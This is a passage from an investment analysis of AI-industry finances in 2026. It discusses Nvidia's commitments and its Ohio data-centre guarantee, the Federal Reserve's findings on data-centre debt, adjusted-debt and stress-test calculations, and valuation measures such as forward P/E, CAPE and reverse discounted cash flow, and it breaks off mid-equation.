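Nvidia's customers owed it $63 billion in July 2026, equal to 60 days of sales (63 / 96.2 × 91). Tunguz points out that the figure was 45 days a quarter earlier. The 15-day increase amounts to about $16 billion in additional credit to customers. But quarterly figures vary with the timing of payments, and the July figure is only a week longer than the 53 days given for October 2025 in a copy of Nvidia's commentary on the data site Boardroom Alpha.

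The order backlog, which US filings call "remaining performance obligations", is contracted revenue that the company hasn't yet earned. If a customer with a $300 billion contract still has to raise the money, that revenue depends partly on the customer's fundraising. An analyst should therefore list the largest customers in the backlog and ask how each one will pay.

A company's purchase commitments are what it has promised to buy. Nvidia's commitments for supply and manufacturing capacity rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $279 billion in mid-2026, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. At a gross margin of 74%, Nvidia spends about $25 billion a quarter on production, so it had committed to roughly 11 quarters of production costs, up from about three. It will use the parts sooner if sales keep growing, but if sales fall, it will have to pay for parts it can't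 sell. GfxSpeak also lists $29 billion of agreements under which Nvidia buys cloud services. Cloud companies are among Nvidia's main customers, so some of this money goes back to businesses that buy its chips.

The lease note gives the payments due on leases that haven't begun. A company records a lease as a liability only when it can start using the building, so a data centre still under construction may appear in just a sentence or two of that note.

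Companies usually disclose guarantees in the note on commitments and contingencies. Many guarantees have little effect on recorded debt because the company considers payment unlikely. Cape Fear Advisors gives the example of Meta, which has guaranteed the value of a data-centre campus in Louisiana but recorded no liability because it considers payment "not probable".

The note on variable interest entities covers special-purpose entities, companies set up to own a single project. The entity borrows to build a data centre, and lenders expect to be repaid because a hyperscaler has signed a long lease. If the hyperscaler doesn't control the entity, it keeps the entity's borrowing off its own balance sheet. The note gives the hyperscaler's maximum exposure to loss, which is the figure to copy.

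### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to help OpenAI lease a data-centre campus in Ohio (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*). It also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy, which belongs to Japan's SoftBank. OpenAI will rent the campus for 20 years, with service expected to begin in 2028 (The Energy Mag, *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus*).

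According to Cape Fear Advisors, the guarantee takes effect as each lease begins, its limit declines over the 20 years, and Nvidia pays only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments. As a made-up example, if OpenAI had a 20% chance of defaulting while the full $105 billion applied, and lenders could recover half of their money elsewhere, Nvidia's expected cost would be $105 billion × 0.2 × 0.5, or $10.5 billion. Even if those odds were right, that figure would understate the burden on shareholders, because Nvidia would have to pay $52.5 billion just as it lost one of its biggest sources of demand, and investors value money most in that kind of year.

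In *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, Hong (2026) reports that Nvidia had considered a guarantee of roughly $250 billion, and links the smaller sum of $105 billion to concerns about artificial demand for chips. The smaller sum is still 30 times the $3.5 billion of guarantees in Nvidia's mid-2026 accounts.

### What the Federal Reserve found

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026 was the first edition with a section on borrowing for data centres. The section covers Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. According to Lichtenberg, the seven had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that hadn't begun. They had another $2 trillion or more in guarantees of assets' resale value and in take-or-pay contracts, which oblige the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the goods. Barr said that these obligations had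 grown faster than recorded debt. He expected recorded debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year, but EconoTimes reports that it had already done so by mid-2026.

Across the industry, the Fed found that borrowers had raised $680 billion for advanced computing by October, most of it issued by technology companies with investment-grade credit ratings. Advanced computing's share of new investment-grade debt from nonfinancial companies had risen from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. Outstanding public debt for advanced computing exceeded $1.1 trillion. Neither total covers all the borrowing. Mercer (2026), in *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, explains that the $680 billion includes public bonds and those sold to large institutions under Rule 144A, but leaves out another class of private placement. The $599 billion in his title is a market estimate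 that uses a different definition. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, spoke of more than $800 billion in AI-linked borrowing for the full year, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

The Fed's main concern is how these deals connect strong companies with weak ones. A developer with poor credit can borrow because a technology giant has promised to rent the building. A cloud start-up can borrow to buy chips because the chipmaker, often a shareholder in the start-up, guarantees their resale value. 樊 reports that the Fed uses the term "circular financing" for this combination. The Fed concluded that the big companies could lose much more in a downturn than their balance sheets suggest.

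High-yield bond funds, life insurers, private-debt vehicles and business development companies (funds that lend to smaller businesses) hold the riskier debt. The largest US banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure, but this includes exposure to cash-rich technology companies and utilities, so it is not an estimate of what banks would lose. The Fed described the banking system as sound.

Barr was less worried about direct losses, because banks have plenty of capital and the debt behind the boom is still limited. The cloud companies' total investment and borrowing had not yet passed those of telecom companies in the cycle that began in 1995, though 樊 reports that the pace of investment may soon pass that of the telecom companies. Barr worried more about hedge funds that have borrowed heavily and might have to sell quickly after a sharp fall. He also thought sell-offs could get worse because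 investors don't know who would bear the losses. Investors who can't see a company's exposure may leave it out of the share price until something goes wrong, and then mark down every company that might be exposed.

### Why $3 trillion of commitments is not $3 trillion of debt

The $3 trillion total counts payments at face value, even though they fall due over decades. Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease at 10 a year, with the first payment due in three years. The face value is 150. At a 6% interest rate, the payments are worth 97 when the lease starts in two years, and 86 today.

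Debt is money that a company has already received and must repay. Under a purchase contract, the company gets something for its payment that it may be able to use or resell. It pays on a guarantee only if someone else defaults. The Fed warned that these obligations are "not directly comparable" with debt.

Cape Fear Advisors recalculated the total as $3.18 trillion. Purchase and supply contracts made up $1.93 trillion of this and leases $1.14 trillion, including $329 billion at Microsoft. Guarantees for other companies came to $115 billion, or about 4%, with Alphabet providing $51 billion and Broadcom and Meta just under $30 billion each. Nvidia signed its Ohio guarantee after the date of the accounts, and including it raises guarantees to $220 billion, or 7%. The recalculation is close to the Fed's totals, but the Fed hasn't published exactly what it counted. Some of the commitments may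 have little to do with AI, since Alphabet's $707 billion of contracts includes content as well as supplies and energy.

The 4% shows that technology giants have not guaranteed $3 trillion of other companies' debts, but it doesn't measure how far the giants depend on those companies. If a cloud company leases a building to serve an AI lab and the lab fails, the cloud company still owes the rent, which is included in the 36% for leases.

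### Converting commitments into a debt-like figure

An analyst can add the different obligations together after adjusting each for when it falls due and how likely it is to cause a loss:

$$\text{Adjusted debt} = D + PV(L) + a \times PV(K) + p \times s \times G$$

*D* is recorded debt, *L* is the payments on leases that have not yet begun, *K* is purchase contracts, *G* is the limit on guarantees, and *PV* is present value. *a* is the share of purchases that the company could neither use nor resell in a slump, *p* is the chance that a guarantee comes due, and *s* is the share of the limit that the company would then lose.

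The table applies this to the seven companies, in billions of dollars, with *a* at 25%, *p* at 20% and *s* at 50%. It treats every lease like the 15-year example and spreads purchases evenly over five years.

| Obligation | Face value | Present value | Share counted | Debt-like amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded debt | 800 | 800 | 100% | 800 |
| Leases not yet begun | 1,140 | 657 | 100% | 657 |
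| Purchase contracts | 1,930 | 1,626 | 25% | 406 |
| Guarantees, including Ohio | 220 | 220 | 10% | 22 |
| Total | 4,090 | | | 1,885 |

On these assumptions the companies owe the equivalent of about $1.9 trillion, more than twice their recorded debt but less than half of the face value. The Bank of England's estimate of just over $4 trillion for hyperscalers, which Mercer cites, also combines debt and commitments, so it is comparable to the face value in the table. Most of the uncertainty comes from purchase contracts. The total would be about $1.5 trillion if the companies could use everything they had ordered, and about $3.1 trillion if they could use none of it. The assumed odds on the guarantees have little effect on the total for the seven companies but a large effect on Nvidia's.

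Analysts can easily count one contract twice. A lease moves from the commitments note to the balance sheet when it begins, so an analyst who mixes accounts from different dates can include it in both. A forecast of capital spending usually includes chips that the company has already ordered, so adding the purchase contract counts those chips again.

Commitments can also overlap between companies. If Microsoft orders chips from Nvidia and Nvidia orders parts to make them, both commitments are binding, but both depend on the same demand. An investor valuing Nvidia alone should count all of Nvidia's orders, while one assessing the seven companies together should leave out whatever they owe one another. At the Ohio campus, OpenAI's rent, SB Energy's borrowing and Nvidia's guarantee would all repay the same building costs, so adding the three would greatly exaggerate the possible loss. At its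 Louisiana campus, by contrast, Meta owes rent on the buildings and also guarantees their value at the end of the lease. Both payments can fall due, so Meta adds them in its own figure for maximum exposure. The safest method is to list commitments by building or shipment, with a column for who pays whom.

### Testing what happens if a main customer fails

An invented cloud company has 100 of recorded debt and 60 a year of cash from operations, before interest and capital spending. It has signed the 15-year lease, ordered 80 of chips for delivery over four years and guaranteed up to 40 of a customer's borrowing. With the same assumptions as before, its adjusted debt is 100 + 86 + 17 + 4, or 207, which raises its leverage from 1.7 times yearly cash flow to 3.5 times. This slightly overstates the increase, because the new building isn't producing any revenue yet. If the building will add 12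 a year to cash flow before rent, leverage is 2.9 times.

Now suppose the building has opened and the cloud company's main customer, which provides 24 of the company's 72 in yearly cash flow, goes bankrupt. The customer leaves 3 in unpaid bills, and the customer's lenders recover half of their money and collect the other 20 on the guarantee. The cloud company can cut its capital spending only from 35 to 20, because it has already ordered 20 of chips for each year.

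| | Normal year | Year of failure | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 72 | 48 | 48 |
| Unpaid bills | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Payment on the guarantee | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Interest | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Rent on the new building | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Capital spending | −35 | −20 | −20 |
| Cash left for shareholders | 22 | −10 | 13 |

The company needs 10 from its savings or from new lenders in the first year, and after that it can cover its own costs. The adjusted-debt figure included only 4 for the guarantee, which was correct as an average but far too low for the year the customer fails. A slump in AI demand would probably hurt other customers as well. If their spending cuts reduce the remaining cash flow by a fifth, the shortfall doubles to 20 and only 3 is left in the following year.

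The stress test also helps to show whether the risk is priced in. At a required return of 8%, the company's shares would be worth 275 if the 22 a year lasted forever, and about 141 if the customer failed in the coming year and the 13 then lasted forever. Leaving risk premiums aside, a market value of 248 would imply a 20% chance that the customer fails.

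## Reading forward earnings multiples

Few investors run a stress test like this on every company they own. Most start with the forward P/E, which is the share price divided by the earnings per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months. The formula for a share whose cash grows at a steady rate also explains this multiple. If a company pays out a fraction *b* of next year's earnings *E*₁, its owners receive *b* × *E*₁ next year. Dividing the price by *E*₁ gives

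$$\frac{P}{E_1} = \frac{b}{r - g}$$

In the earlier example, a share was worth 120 because investors expected it to pay 6, required a return *r* of 8% and expected growth *g* of 3%. If the company earns 10 a share, its payout is 60% and its forward P/E is 0.6 / 0.05, or 12.

The company grows by reinvesting whatever it doesn't pay out. Reinvesting 40% of earnings produces 3% growth if new projects return 7.5% a year. If they return 15%, growth is 6% and the P/E is 30. But if they return only 5%, less than investors require, reinvesting more destroys value, and raising the share of earnings reinvested from 40% to 60% lowers the P/E from 10 to 8. Hyperscalers are reinvesting on a very large scale, and nobody yet knows what their data centres will return.

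The same multiple fits many combinations of payout, required return and growth. With a 60% payout, a P/E of 17.7 is right if investors require 8% and expect growth of 4.6%, or if they require 10% and expect 6.6%. In the second case investors require two percentage points more for risk, but an analyst can't see that from the multiple alone. An 80% payout with a required return of 8% and growth of 3.5% gives almost the same P/E. Even a half-point drop in expected growth, from 4.6% to 4.1% in the first combination, cuts the P/E from 17.7 to 15.4.

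### Why the S&P 500's multiple fell in 2026

The S&P 500's forward P/E was 17.7 on 5 November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). That was below the five-year average of 19.8 and the ten-year average of 19.1, but just above the fifteen-year average of 17.6. FactSet called it that month the lowest ratio in more than three years. The ratio had started the year at 22.0, FactSet's figure for 31 December.

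A price is earnings multiplied by the P/E, so an analyst can split any price change into those two parts. Forecast earnings rose 34% between the start of the year and 5 November, and the index rose 7%:

$$1.07 = 1.34 \times 0.80$$

The multiple therefore fell by about 20%. If it had stayed at 22.0, the index would have risen 34%. The multiple began falling well before the November sell-off. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Yardeni Research's figures for the year to 21 October, when forecasts rose 31%, the index rose 13.3% and the multiple fell 13.5%.

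Butters, FactSet's senior earnings analyst, found that the S&P 500's forward P/E had climbed to 23.1 by late October 2025 mainly because share prices had risen. At the time, analysts expected the index to earn $304.88 a share in 2026. By early December 2026 it was on course to earn $367.07, 20% more, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). Investors who thought the market was expensive in 2025 because they distrusted the forecasts were wrong about 2026 profits.

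The forecast for 2027 was $427.70 in early December, another 17% higher. The index closed at 7,377 on 6 November, which is 17.2 times that forecast.

These multiples are only as accurate as the profit forecasts behind them. If profits come in 20% below forecast, buyers on 5 November will have paid 17.7 / 0.8, or about 22 times earnings, the same multiple as at the start of the year. A 7% shortfall would raise the multiple to its ten-year average. Analysts' forecasts a year ahead are usually too high, but past multiples were based on the same sort of forecasts, so only an unusually large shortfall would make comparisons with them misleading.

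A 20% shortfall is plausible. In December 2025 FactSet estimated that companies in the index would keep 13.9% of their 2026 sales as profit, the highest share since its records began in 2008 and well above the ten-year average of 11.0%. A return to 11.0% on the same sales would cut profits by 21%. Margins may not return to that average, however, because the index now contains more technology companies with high margins.

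That shift also makes old multiples a poor basis for judging current ones. Global shares traded at nearly 19 times forward earnings in January, but would have traded at about 17 times with the sector weights of 20 years earlier, according to UBS's *Are equity valuations too high?* (2026).

### Cheap shares or doubtful profits

Optimists take the lower multiple as a sign that shares have become cheaper. In *US MARKETS CALL*, Yardeni (2026) called 2026 an "earnings-led bull market" and the backlash against AI a minor setback. Nucleus Wealth, an Australian investment firm, argued that shares don't normally get cheaper relative to earnings in a speculative bubble.

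Other analysts think the bubble is in earnings. In *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026), John Higgins, an economist at Capital Economics, said that technology multiples had been falling since about October 2025, so a bubble in valuations had arguably burst. He worried that profits had risen too far and could drop if demand for AI disappointed or the wider economy weakened. The investment research firm BCA Research also calls AI "primarily an earnings bubble", though its indicators of AI demand did not suggest that the bubble was about to burst. In *The Earnings Bubble Risk*, its strategist Pramanik considers an earnings bubble more dangerous for the economy than a valuation bubble, because a reversal could leave excess capacity and weak investment as well as falling share prices.

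A low multiple has been poor protection in the past. In BlockBeats' *BCA Chief Discusses AI Bubble Peak* (2026), BCA's Peter Berezin says homebuilders and banks looked cheap before 2008 because their profits were unsustainably high. Montgomery Investment Management notes that the S&P 500 traded at only about 15 times forward earnings before the crashes of 1987 and 2008.

But shares aren't necessarily overpriced in an earnings bubble. Suppose investors still paid 22 times earnings for profits they expected to last, and nothing for the rest. For every 100 of profit analysts forecast in January, they forecast 134 in November, but the price rose only enough to pay for 107. Investors would be treating the other 27, or 20% of the November forecast, as temporary. The price would already reflect a 20% fall in profits, so the shares would be overpriced only if profits fell further and didn't recover.

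A higher required return could explain the lower multiple just as well. With a 60% payout, the gap between *r* and *g* is 2.7 points at a multiple of 22.0 and 3.4 points at 17.7. If growth expectations didn't change, an increase of about two-thirds of a point in the required return would be enough to explain the drop. Michel Lerner of the bank UBS argued similarly in MarketWatch's *AI stocks haven't played by the normal valuation rules* (2026) that investors focus more on expensive valuations and weak balance sheets when interest rates are high.

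Critics of the earnings-bubble argument have some evidence. Goldman Sachs notes that profit margins have risen during the AI boom, whereas they shrank in the late 1990s. Profit growth has also spread beyond the Magnificent Seven. In October analysts expected fourth-quarter earnings to grow 30.6% at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 and 23.6% at the seven, according to EconoTimes' *FactSet Sees S&P 500’s Other 493 Outpacing Magnificent Seven in Q4 Earnings* (2026). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 493 include Micron. Laura Cooper of the asset manager Nuveen cites the hyperscalers' order backlogs as a sign of strong future revenue, which is reasonable for customers that can pay from their own income.

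Profit margins can be used to argue either side. In the late 1990s, shrinking margins were a warning that profits were in trouble. There was no such warning in 2026, but margins were at a record high and so had further to fall.

### Why chipmakers look cheapest when profits peak

Memory-chip makers are the clearest example of how a low multiple can mislead. Their chips are largely interchangeable, and new factories take years to build. When demand jumps, prices rise sharply, and most of the increase becomes profit. Livewire Markets' *Stop asking if there's a stock market bubble* describes how new factories usually then open, supply far exceeds demand and prices collapse. Investors who expect this won't pay much for a boom year's earnings, so Micron has traded at three or four times earnings at past peaks, according to Nucleus Wealth.

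Take an invented chipmaker that pays out everything it earns. Investors require 10% a year and expect profits of 30 next year, 20 the year after and 8 a year from then on. The company is worth

$$\frac{30}{1.1} + \frac{20}{1.1^2} + \frac{8 / 0.1}{1.1^2} = 110$$

The company's forward P/E is 110 / 30, or 3.7. A few years later it is in a slump, and investors expect earnings of 2 next year and 8 a year after that. Its value is now about 75 and its forward P/E is 37. The multiple is ten times higher although the share price is a third lower, and both prices were correct for the earnings investors expected.

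Dividing the price by profit in an average year instead gives multiples of 13.7 in the boom and 9.3 in the slump, which correctly show that the shares are more expensive in the boom. But an average year's profit is hard to estimate after AI has changed the market for memory.

In June 2026 the whole index traded at 21.5 times forward earnings, Nvidia at 21 and Broadcom at 24, according to Tom Essaye of Sevens Report Research, as reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界. Micron traded at only 10, though its share price had risen 770% in a year, and the storage company SanDisk traded at 14. Essaye took the low multiples as a sign that investors doubted these profits would last. He argued that all four companies would lose orders if Google cancelled ten data centres.

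Investors may have doubted less than he thought. At a required return of 10%, a company that pays out all its earnings is worth ten times next year's profit if profit never changes. Investors who expected Micron's profits to collapse as they had in earlier cycles would have paid much less than that, unless they expected profits to rise much further first. Micron's multiple of 10 therefore suggests that investors expected little growth but not a typical memory bust.

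The historical record is a reason for more caution. Lerner expects the yearly cash that semiconductor companies earn on the money invested in them to triple, as a rate of return, between 2024 and 2027. Since 1950 only 1% of companies had achieved such a rise, and only 16% of those still had as high a return five years later. The figures don't show how far the other 84% fell, so some may have remained far more profitable than before the rise. Phillips (2026), in *Strategist Defends Semiconductor Rally Despite Bubble Fears*, reports a Fidelity strategist's reply that prices may reflect something the sceptics don't understand. That is possible, but someone could give the same reply to defend any price.

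### Telling doubt from cheapness

Where multiples fell can help investors tell why. Multiples should fall mostly for AI shares if investors have come to doubt AI profits or want more return for AI risk, and across the market if they want a higher return on all shares. The evidence for 2026 points to some of each. By May, forecasts had risen faster than prices in most of the index's eleven sectors, which lowered their multiples, according to Morningstar's *Stocks in this sector of the S&P 500 are getting more attractive* (2026). In early November, by contrast, Yardeni found that a version of the S&P 500 that weights all companies equally was still near its record high, and that the losses were concentrated in AI shares. That sell-off followed elections that raised fears of political limits on data centres. In MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's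 expectations* (2026), Mehmet Beceren of Rosenberg Research said that markets were pricing in a rising risk of a "sudden stop" in the AI build-out.

Chip prices and factory plans are better evidence about future profits than the forecasts are. If memory prices stay high after new factories open, the optimists are probably right that the shares were cheap. If prices fall while the number of chips sold keeps growing, AI demand may be healthy but the profits temporary. Yardeni Research, though optimistic about the market, questioned how long chipmakers could keep their pricing power.

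Rising forecasts are weak evidence against the doubters. Berezin warns that in past cycles share prices often peaked months before analysts began to cut their estimates. Shares therefore look cheaper on forward P/E at the start of a downturn, because prices have fallen and forecasts haven't.

Companies' third-quarter earnings also beat analysts' estimates by only 2.7%, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%. Profit growth may be slowing, or analysts may have corrected their estimates after a year of setting them too low. Citigroup's strategists called the smaller beats a "new normal", according to MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026).

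### How accounts can flatter the earnings

Even a correct forecast can mislead if the earnings overstate how much money the business makes. Kiplinger's *Are We in an AI Earnings Bubble?* lists circular financing, unsustainable cash flow and allegations of aggressive accounting among the possible distortions.

A company that buys servers spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, and the amount it deducts from profit each year is called depreciation. If it spreads a $100 billion cost over six years, depreciation is $16.7 billion a year; over three years, it is $33.3 billion. If the company makes $60 billion before depreciation, it would report a profit of $43.3 billion in the first case and $26.7 billion in the second, ignoring tax. A market value of $800 billion would then be 18 or 30 times earnings, even though the company spent the same cash in both cases.

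The right depreciation period depends on how long the servers are worth running. A chip that is too slow to train the newest model can still be used to answer customers' questions, which is a reason to assume a long life. But if a newer chip does the same work with much less electricity, the owner may retire the old one early. Companies disagree about how long to assume. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

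A longer delay affects the profits of the whole index. The chipmaker records its sale at once, but the cloud company records the cost as depreciation over several years, starting when the equipment goes into use. Suppose a cloud company spends 100 a year on servers from a chipmaker with a gross margin of 70%, and both companies are in the index. The table counts a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase and leaves out what the cloud company earns from AI customers.

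| Year | Chipmaker's profit | Depreciation, six-year life | Combined profit | Depreciation, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 70 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 70 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 100 |
| 4 | 70 | 66.7 | 3.3 | 100 |
| 5 | 70 | 83.3 | −13.3 | 100 |
| 6 | 70 | 100 | −30.0 | 100 |

The deal adds 53 to the index's profit in the first year, before any AI customer has paid. By the sixth year it subtracts 30, which is what the servers cost to make, even though spending never fell. To keep combined profit from shrinking, the cloud company must spend more each year or earn more from AI customers. Lerner expects hyperscalers' capital spending to reach about $1.28 trillion in 2028, three times its 2025 level, which would delay the fall in profit and make it larger. The effect on the real index is smaller than in the table because some of the money goes to buildings,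 which last longer than servers, and to chipmakers outside the S&P 500.

Whether a company depreciates its equipment over three years or six matters most early in the build-out. In the third year, the six-year life lowers depreciation by 50. By the sixth year, the expense is the same under both policies because the company is writing off as much equipment as it buys, but if spending keeps growing, the gap never closes.

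Gains on stakes in AI labs are easier to correct. When a lab raises money at a higher valuation, a shareholder can often record the increase as profit without receiving any cash. Rogelberg reports that OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $730 billion in February 2026. Ignoring dilution, an investor with 10% would have gained $23 billion. An analyst who left that in earnings and applied a multiple of 17.7 would add $407 billion to the investor's value for a stake worth $73 billion. It is better to remove the gain from earnings and add the stake at a cautious value. (An investor with enough influence over the lab may instead have to record a share of the lab's losses, which makes its P/E look too high.)

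### Free cash flow as a check

Free cash flow is the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital spending, and the free-cash-flow yield divides that by market value. The assumed life of a server doesn't affect this yield. A cloud company worth 3,000 that earns 150 a year in cash from its operations and spends 120 on data centres has a free-cash-flow yield of only 1%. With depreciation of 40, the same company reports a profit of 110, which gives it a P/E of 27 and an earnings yield (earnings divided by price) of 3.7%.

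Free cash flow deducts the full price of a data centre when the company pays for it, even though the data centre will serve customers for years. If the company cut its capital spending to 40, its yield would jump to 3.7%. It might make that cut because AI demand had failed, so the yield can improve just as the outlook gets worse. The bias is reversed for chipmakers, whose free cash flow is highest while their customers are building fastest.

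The S&P 500's forward P/E of 17.7 equals an earnings yield of 5.65%. The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026) compares this with the 4.86% yield on ten-year US government bonds on 6 November, a gap of 0.79 percentage points. The free-cash-flow yield would roughly equal the earnings yield if companies spent only enough to replace what wears out. If capital spending exceeds depreciation by more than 14% of profits, and there are no other differences between free cash flow and earnings, the free-cash-flow yield falls below the bond yield. That alone wouldn't make shares overpriced, because profits can grow, unlike the interest on a bond.

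Cresset Capital's *Market Update 6/30/26* (2026) argues that the AI leaders have substantial free cash flow and pay for most of their investment out of operations. This fairly described the strongest companies in June, but the industry had borrowed $680 billion by October, which shows how heavily the build-out depended on debt.

### The ten-year earnings multiple

The cyclically adjusted P/E, or CAPE, divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, which reduces the effect of boom-year profits. The economist Robert Shiller popularised it in 2000. Redwheel (2026), a fund manager, gives the ratio's earlier peaks as 32.6 in September 1929 and 44.2 in December 1999. The Culled Criterion put it at 38.9 on 6 November 2026, more than twice its long-run average of 17.5.

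The same index therefore traded at 17.7 times next year's expected earnings and 38.9 times its average earnings over ten years. With the index at 7,377, those multiples imply forecast earnings of about $417 a share and average earnings of about $190. Investors who use the forward P/E treat all of the forecast profit as lasting, while those who use CAPE treat more than half of it as if it might not last. Someone who expected half of the increase over the ten-year average to last would divide the index by about $303 and get a multiple of 24.

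The choice of measure also changes how much of past gains is attributed to earnings rather than higher valuations. In June, Higgins calculated that the rise in CAPE since early 2023 accounted for just over two-thirds of the S&P 500's rally, according to *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says* (2026). By the forward P/E, earnings explain all of the index's rise in 2026. These results cover different periods, but the measures also treat recent profits differently. Recent profits affect the forward P/E immediately, while each year's profits make up only a tenth of the earnings average used in CAPE.

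CAPE's main weakness is that it makes growing companies look more expensive even when their growth is permanent. If a company's profits rise 2% a year after inflation, its CAPE is about 9% higher than its price divided by the latest year's earnings. At 8% a year it is 38% higher, even without a boom or bubble. CAPE also averages earnings over a decade in which the index's mix of companies changed a great deal, and it gives little help with timing.

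Adjusting CAPE for unusually high profits can also go too far. Joachim Klement and Francisca Reis of the broker Panmure Liberum put CAPE at about 41 in the summer of 2026, but at 67.6 if earnings returned to a more normal path, according to 金融界's *AI狂潮掩盖危险信号！华尔街警告* (2026). That increase requires the ten-year average of earnings to fall by 39%. If the latest year's profit were twice the average, halving it would lower the average by only 10% and raise CAPE to about 46. The higher figure makes sense only if profits were far above normal for much of the decade.

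### Multiples in 2000 and 2026

AI shares were much cheaper relative to forward earnings in 2026 than technology shares were at the dot-com peak. Cresset Capital puts the Magnificent Seven at 27 to 31 times forward earnings in June, compared with 52 to 66 times for the seven largest companies of the earlier boom. UBS puts the market leaders of 1999 at more than 80 times. The gap is widest between the main equipment suppliers. Cisco, which made the hardware that connected the internet, once traded at more than 200 times its previous year's earnings, while Nvidia was below 50 in January 2026 (Ren and Reinicke, 2026, *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?*).

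The old figures vary partly because analysts calculate them differently. CaixaBank Research gets a multiple of 59 for the seven largest technology companies in 2000 by dividing their prices by the profits they later earned, rather than the profits analysts expected. This test is stricter because it includes any shortfall from forecasts. Investors can't apply it to the companies of 2026 until those companies report their profits. If those profits turned out to be half of what analysts forecast, a multiple of 30 would become 60.

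The gap is narrower for the market as a whole. US shares peaked at about 26 times forward earnings in 1999–2000, according to Livewire Markets' *Bubble trouble*. In November 2026 they traded at 17.7 times, and profits would have to fall 32% short of forecasts for that price to equal 26 times actual earnings. GMO (2026), an investment firm that considers AI a bubble, points out that investors at the peaks of 1929 and 2000 paid record multiples on record earnings. In November 2026 they were paying a below-average multiple on record earnings, so the danger lay much more in the earnings than in the multiple.

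## Working back from a price to the profits it requires

An ordinary valuation uses a profit forecast to estimate what a company is worth. An analyst who distrusts such forecasts can instead use a reverse discounted cash flow, which starts from the market price and calculates the profit that would justify it. The analyst can then compare that profit with what the company earns and what its customers could spend.

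The calculation needs the company's market value *P*, a required return *r*, a horizon of *T* years, and the multiple of earnings *m* that investors will pay at the end. If the company pays nothing out along the way, shareholders earn *r* only if its value grows by *r* every year. Dividing the final value by the multiple gives the profit it must then be earning:

$$E_T = \frac{P(1+r)^T}{m}$$

Nvidia was worth $4.49 trillion in March 2026, according to Sarkar and Wells's *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026). An investor who requires a return of 10% a year needs it to be worth $11.6 trillion in March 2036. At 20 times earnings, that takes a yearly profit of about $582 billion. If 8% a year is enough, the required profit is about $485 billion. The table gives the required profit under other assumptions.

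| Required return | 15 times earnings | 20 times earnings | 25 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 646 | 485 | 388 |
| 10% | 776 | 582 | 466 |
| 12% | 930 | 697 | 558 |

It is easy to choose the final multiple carelessly. If a company pays out 80% of its profit and investors require a 10% annual return, a multiple of 20 is right only if they still expect profit to grow 6% a year forever. That growth would be hard to sustain for a company already earning $582 billion. A multiple of 15 assumes growth of only 4.7% a year but raises the required profit to $776 billion.

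Payouts to shareholders reduce the profit that a price requires. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If it continued at that rate, it would pay out about 2.5% of its March value each year. Its value would then have to grow only 7.5% a year to give shareholders the 10% return, and the required profit would fall to $463 billion.

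### Nvidia's profit, market and rivals

Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter, or $261 billion at a yearly rate. Profit has to grow about 8% a year to reach $582 billion in ten years. Revenue had more than doubled over the previous year, so the March price looks undemanding by the standard of past growth.

The size of the market is a harder test. Nvidia keeps about 56% of its revenue as profit, and at that margin $582 billion of profit requires $1.03 trillion of sales. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which the whole industry's capital spending on AI, some of which goes on buildings and power, reaches about $1.6 trillion in 2031. If rival chips pushed Nvidia's margin down to 30%, it would need $1.94 trillion of sales, which is more than all of that spending. The model's figure may be too low, since it started from $765 billion for 2026 and Goldman has since forecast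 more than $1 trillion for that year. Even so, competition looks like a bigger threat to the March price than slow growth does.

The starting profit may also be too high. If half of the $261 billion is temporary, the other half would have to grow 16% a year to reach the same target.

The required profit rises in proportion to market value, so the result is easy to update for a new share price. Nvidia's profit and earnings per share imply about 24 billion shares, so each $10 increase in the share price adds about $240 billion to market value and $31 billion to the profit required in year ten. At a market value of $6 trillion, Nvidia would have to earn $778 billion that year, three times its current rate.

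### The chance of failure at which the price is fair

A single profit target leaves out the possibility that something goes wrong. An analyst can include it by valuing several outcomes and weighting them by probability. These three outcomes for Nvidia are invented, with values discounted at 10% a year.

| Outcome | Profit in year ten | Multiple | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending keeps growing | $700 billion | 20 | $5.40 trillion |
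| A main customer defaults | $400 billion | 20 | $3.08 trillion |
| Funding for AI stops | $150 billion | 15 | $0.87 trillion |

Suppose the customer default has a 15% chance, and call the chance of a funding stop *q*. The price is fair when

$$4.49 = 5.40 \times (0.85 - q) + 3.08 \times 0.15 + 0.87 \times q$$

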